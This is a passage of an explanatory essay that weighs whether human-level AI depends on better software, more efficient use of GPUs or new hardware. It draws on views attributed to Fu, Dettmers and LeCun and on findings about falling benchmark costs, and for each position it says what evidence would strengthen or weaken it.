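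Fu's claim about training has independent support. The Information reports, citing a person who saw an internal memo, that xAI used only about 11% of the peak capacity of some 500,000 GPUs. But raising utilization from 20% to 100% would provide only five times as much computation, and no real program reaches 100%. Training with 4-bit numbers could at most double the speed again on a Rubin chip.

His inference figure partly reflects the memory bottleneck Dettmers has in mind. Better software can form larger batches or move less data, but it can't make the memory faster.

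Fu's position would be stronger if companies regularly trained large models at 50% of peak or more. Dettmers's would be stronger if performance per dollar at a fixed precision stayed flat for several generations and AI progress stalled despite larger data centres. His forecast of one or two more years runs until late 2027, so data centre growth in 2026 doesn't yet refute it.

### Software, GPUs or new hardware

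The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the missing part is software. He argues that language models lack a good model of the physical world and can't plan well, and that human-level AI needs a different design. *The case for AGI by 2030* still quotes him as expecting AGI in "several years". The roundworm *C. elegans* supports the general point that fast enough hardware doesn't provide the right program. LeCun's view would be more convincing if a new design learned from far less data than language models and planned better on the same chips, and less convincing if larger language models overcame these weaknesses without a new design.

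Others see no need for a new design or new hardware, because models on GPUs and TPUs kept improving through 2025 and 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Chips improved by a factor of only about 1.5 each year, so most of the decline must have come from better algorithms, more efficient operation and competition between suppliers. According to the paper, however, much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models. New abilities may therefore be unaffordable even as the price of existing ones falls.

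The strongest evidence that human-level AI doesn't need new hardware would be a system on ordinary accelerators that did people's cognitive work for less than their wages. If models reached human level only at many times the cost of those wages, the case for new hardware would be much stronger. To show that new hardware could help, its developers would need to run a model with tens of billions of weights on it, match the quality of a current accelerator serving large batches, and measure a large saving in energy or cost for the complete machine.
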